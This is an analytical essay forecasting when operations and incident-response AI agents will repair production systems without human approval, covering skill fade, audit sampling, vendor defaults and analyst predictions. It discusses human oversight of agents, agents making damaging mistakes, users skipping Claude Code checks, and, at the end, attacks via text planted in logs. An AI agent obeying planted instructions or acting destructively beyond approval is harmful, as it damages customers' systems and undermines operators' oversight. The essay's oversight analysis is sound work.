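Executives tend to be more optimistic about AI than engineers. In the SRE Report 2026, as summarised by LogicMonitor, 60% of directors said AI had reduced toil, meaning repetitive manual operations work, but only 38% of individual engineers did. A PagerDuty survey in APMdigest's *75% of Companies Consider AI Essential to Operations* found that 81% of executives trust agents to act for the company in a crisis. That measures general trust, and many of those executives probably don't set the agents' permissions.

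The same report found that 18% of organisations had adopted agents of any kind and 38% planned to within a year. If Darktrace's 14% also held for those adopters, about one organisation in 40 would let an agent make repairs alone. This estimate is crude because it combines figures from two different groups of people, but it is a useful corrective to the 81%.

### Losing the skill to take over

When agents do the routine repairs, engineers are left with the unfamiliar ones. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem with this arrangement in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched for months is out of practice when she has to take over, which is when skill is most needed.

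Having people watch the system doesn't work well either. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Asking them to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators also need to know what the system is currently doing. In the plants Bainbridge described, they came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer woken by an agent at 2 a.m. has had no such preparation. Google's AI Operator hands over its whole investigation, which should help, but an engineer who reads the findings still takes longer to understand the incident than one who followed it from the start.

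Papapanagiotou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual repair skills artificially, and want engineers to define guardrails, curate test data and govern agents. Gou Rao, the head of NeuBird, which sells such agents, makes a similar prediction in a piece by NeuBird AI (2026). He expects engineers to decide which actions an agent may take alone.

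Google is right about some of these skills, since nobody needs to remember the exact command for draining a site if Actus fills in the details. But Bainbridge distinguished skill with the controls from knowledge of how the process behaves, and argued that this knowledge also develops only through use and feedback. An engineer who has never traced a cache failure will struggle to write a guardrail for one or notice that the agent has misread it. Google's design depends on that knowledge because it sends unfamiliar incidents to people.

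A shortage of repair skills may take years to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors wouldn't have. Today's on-call engineers learned by repairing systems themselves. Suppose ten of them share 1,000 incidents a month, and an agent takes over the 900 familiar ones. Each engineer then handles ten incidents a month instead of 100, all of them difficult, and new recruits have no easy ones to learn from.

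Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operations teams could do both by replaying old faults on a test system and keeping 5% of all routine incidents, chosen from those in the daytime, for engineers to solve without the agent. In this example, that would be 45 incidents a month, or four or five per engineer. Solving them would also produce independent records for testing the agent, which Google will otherwise have fewer of as AI Operator does more. Some outages would last a little longer, so teams should choose minor ones.

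### What a working audit needs

Auditing changes after they are made works only if operators keep a complete record, choose sensibly which parts to read, have time to read them, and can undo any bad changes they find.

Reviewers need a record of why an agent acted, as well as the command it ran. Google also requires its agents to log the signals they used, the explanations they considered, their reasons for choosing the action and their confidence. The stated reasons may be wrong, but a reviewer can check them against the measurements. Only 27% of respondents to Dynatrace's survey, however, used comprehensive logs and traces to validate their agents' work. Dynatrace sells monitoring software, so it has a reason to publicise a low figure.

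Whether a team can undo a change depends partly on how soon it notices the mistake. Railway now keeps deleted data for 48 hours. A team that reviews its sample of changes every Friday would find Monday's mistaken deletion two days too late. The undo period therefore has to be longer than the interval between audits, so teams need to review actions the next morning if the undo period is short.

Reviewers can stop paying attention during an audit as easily as during an approval. A manager could test them as Anthropic tested its coders, by putting a few known mistakes into the sample and counting how many they catch. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. Planting mistakes in the sample avoids most of that problem if the manager tells reviewers about them afterwards.

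### The hours for 1,000 incidents

In the earlier example of 1,000 incidents a month, the agent proposed 980 repairs. Suppose approving a repair takes five minutes and auditing one properly takes 20, because the reviewer also has to check what happened afterwards.

| Per month | Approve every repair | Audit a random 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to read | 980 | 49 |
| Minutes for each | 5 | 20 |
| Total hours | 82 | 16 |
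| When | At once, day or night | In office hours |

The timing of approvals may matter more than the 66 hours saved. If repairs were spread evenly over the day, approving them would interrupt someone about 11 times in every eight-hour night. Smaller teams face a milder version of the same problem. NeuBird AI reports that 77% of on-call teams get at least ten alerts a day. If each of ten daily alerts needed a repair, approving the repairs would take 25 hours a month, and auditing 5% of them would take five hours.

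A random sample finds few of the worst mistakes. In that example, the agent acting alone makes about nine damaging mistakes a month, and a 5% sample has a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of including any of them. The team will hear about most of these mistakes anyway, because something breaks. The sample is more useful for errors that nobody notices, such as a nightly restart that hides a memory leak.

Measuring the agent's error rate this way also takes a long time. If 9% of repairs are wrong, an estimate from one month's sample has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. After a year, the margin is a little over two points.

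Stratified sampling, which Google uses to pick incidents for human review, makes better use of the same hours. The team divides repairs into groups and samples some more heavily. The team could read all 40 of the month's riskiest changes and nine of the other 940, for a total of 49 repairs, which would still take 16 hours. If six of the nine damaging actions were among those 40, reviewers would see all six.

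### The vendors' steps so far

| Date | Step | Who or what checks each change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AWS Compute Optimizer can delete unused disks by rule | A rule the customer wrote |
| March 2026 | Microsoft puts Azure SRE Agent on general sale | A person, or nobody in Autonomous mode |
| May 2026 | Google describes AI Operator, which repairs minor incidents in its own systems | Actus |
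| By June 2026 | Microsoft makes Autonomous the default for incident response plans | Nobody, if the agent has permission |
| August 2026 | AWS's agent makes its first changes | A person |
| August 2026 | Anthropic makes auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans | A classifier |
| November 2026 | PagerDuty launches Paige under its new name, for use with approval or alone in "lower-risk situations" | A person, in the documented features |
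| December 2026 | AWS previews Greenlight | Rules that people approved |

Every step in the table gives software more to do, but only two changed a default. AWS's August step moved its agent from L1 to L2 on Google's scale. Microsoft's agent had already passed L2.

No vendor publishes how many customers let its agent act alone in production. Microsoft says its agents resolve up to half of its own incidents without people, but that figure doesn't cover its customers. It advises newcomers to avoid broad goals such as managing everything and to begin with one service and one problem they already recognise, which suggests a slow start.

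### Predictions and who makes them

The boldest forecast, from the analyst firm Gartner, is that human involvement in IT operations workflows will fall from 95% in 2025 to 40% by 2028. The forecast is quoted in Itential's *Gartner Predicts 2026*, and Itential uses it to advertise its software for controlling autonomous operations agents. The number depends heavily on what counts as a workflow. Dynatrace's survey from late 2025 put human verification at 69%, compared with Gartner's 95% for the same year, so the two can't be measuring the same thing.

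Gartner's other forecasts all start near 5% and climb steeply:

- 70% of enterprises will use agents in infrastructure operations by 2029, up from under 5% in 2025, according to Itential.
- 85% will use AI tools for site reliability engineering by 2029, also from under 5%, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Gartner names Komodor key vendor in AI SRE tooling* (2026).
- 70% of organisations will adopt "autonomous reliability practices" by 2030, up from 5% in 2026, according to PagerDuty's *Autonomous Reliability*.

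Vendors often repeat such figures, and Gartner sells the reports behind them. The first two predictions could easily come true without much change in who approves repairs, since a company that uses one agent to summarise alerts would count. The third is a stronger claim, though the word "practices" is very vague.

Most older predictions have done badly. In 2011 the Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri coined "NoOps" for the complete removal of manual operations work. Data Center Knowledge's *NoOps* calls it a pipe dream that is edging closer to reality. DBTA's *5 Cloud Predictions from Oracle for 2020 and Beyond* reported Oracle's prediction that 90% of manual IT operations and data management tasks would be completely automated by 2025. Oracle was selling its Autonomous Database at the time. The SRE Report 2026 puts median toil, or repetitive work, at 34% of engineers' time. Oracle was counting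 tasks rather than time, but engineers probably wouldn't spend a third of their time on repetitive work if 90% of it had been automated.

Another prediction comes due this month: APMdigest reported Gartner's forecast that 30% of enterprises would automate more than half of their network activities by 2026. It may be impossible to check this without an agreed list of network activities. Kephart and Chess's 2003 prediction that software would advise first and act later has held up best, though they set no date for it.

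### Estimates for 2027 and 2029

The probabilities below are the author's estimates. They cover incident agents that AWS, Microsoft and Google sell to customers for production systems, so they exclude autoscalers and Compute Optimizer. Reversible actions are restarts, capacity increases and rollbacks of a single service. In each cell, the first figure is for the end of 2027 and the second is for the end of 2029.

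| The agent acts without approval of the individual change | Offered by at least two of the three | Default at two or more, with the permissions to act | Used by most customers who run such an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | 80% / 95% | 15% / 45% | 35% / 70% |
| Changes to configuration and networks | 45% / 80% | 4% / 20% | 10% / 40% |
| Deletion or permissions | 10% / 35% | 1% / 5% | 2% / 8% |

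Microsoft already offers what the first two rows describe, and permission changes as well if the customer lets the agent assign roles. The first column therefore needs only one more vendor. AWS has built nearly everything it needs for reversible actions, and Google has been running AI Operator on its own systems. Agents' ability to diagnose and repair faults will probably improve quickly enough not to be the main obstacle.

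Defaults will probably change more slowly than products, because a vendor that ships a permissive default takes some of the blame for what follows. Users can move sooner than the default, as Claude Code users did when they skipped its checks before Anthropic changed the setting. They can also take much longer to adopt a feature than vendors take to offer it, as happened with vertical autoscaling in Kubernetes.

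Failed projects will slow adoption too. In a survey of 782 infrastructure leaders, Gartner (2026) found that only 28% of AI uses in their field fully succeeded and met ROI expectations, while 20% failed outright. A team that has just abandoned one agent is unlikely to let the next one change production systems without approval.

Staffing, however, pushes operators toward auditing. In an interview that Stevens reported, Ramakrishnan of NeuBird said that platform teams are staying the same size or shrinking while the infrastructure they manage grows. He was promoting a product, but a team in that position will find it hard to spare 82 hours a month for approvals.

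Configuration and network changes come later because a small mistake can spread widely, as happened in Google's June 2025 outage. Deletion and permissions come last because waiting for approval does so little harm. If vendors put a recovery period on every deletion, as Railway did, ordinary deletions would become effectively reversible and the 2029 figures in the bottom row would be too low.

These estimates fit Gartner's 40% by 2028 only if most of its workflows are investigations, tickets and simple repairs.

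### Events that would change the pace

A vendor could best speed up the shift by publishing the error rate of repairs its agent makes alone, including how much damage the wrong ones did. A rate below 1% over thousands of incidents would persuade many operators.

Greenlight could also help if it works well outside its preview. *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers* (Hof, 2026) describes keeping agents within bounds as hard but critical for large companies. For banks, it would be decisive if a supervisor accepted that approving a response plan satisfies DORA. Otherwise, banks will probably approve emergency repairs afterwards and keep requiring prior approval for other changes.

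A large outage could temporarily reverse the shift. The author estimates a 25% chance that, by the end of 2027, a vendor or major customer will publicly blame an operations agent acting without approval for an outage that affects many companies for over an hour. If that happened early in 2027, the 35% estimate for customers' use of reversible actions at the end of that year should fall to about 20%, and the 2029 estimate should fall less. After the DynamoDB outage, AWS fixed its automation and announced no new approval step.

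An attack using text planted in logs would probably do more lasting harm to confidence than an ordinary bug, especially if it worked against many customers of the same agent at once. A bug affects the systems that contain it and the vendor can fix it, but attackers would look for another way in. Operators would have reason to withdraw the agent's write permissions until the vendor could show that the agent ignored such text.
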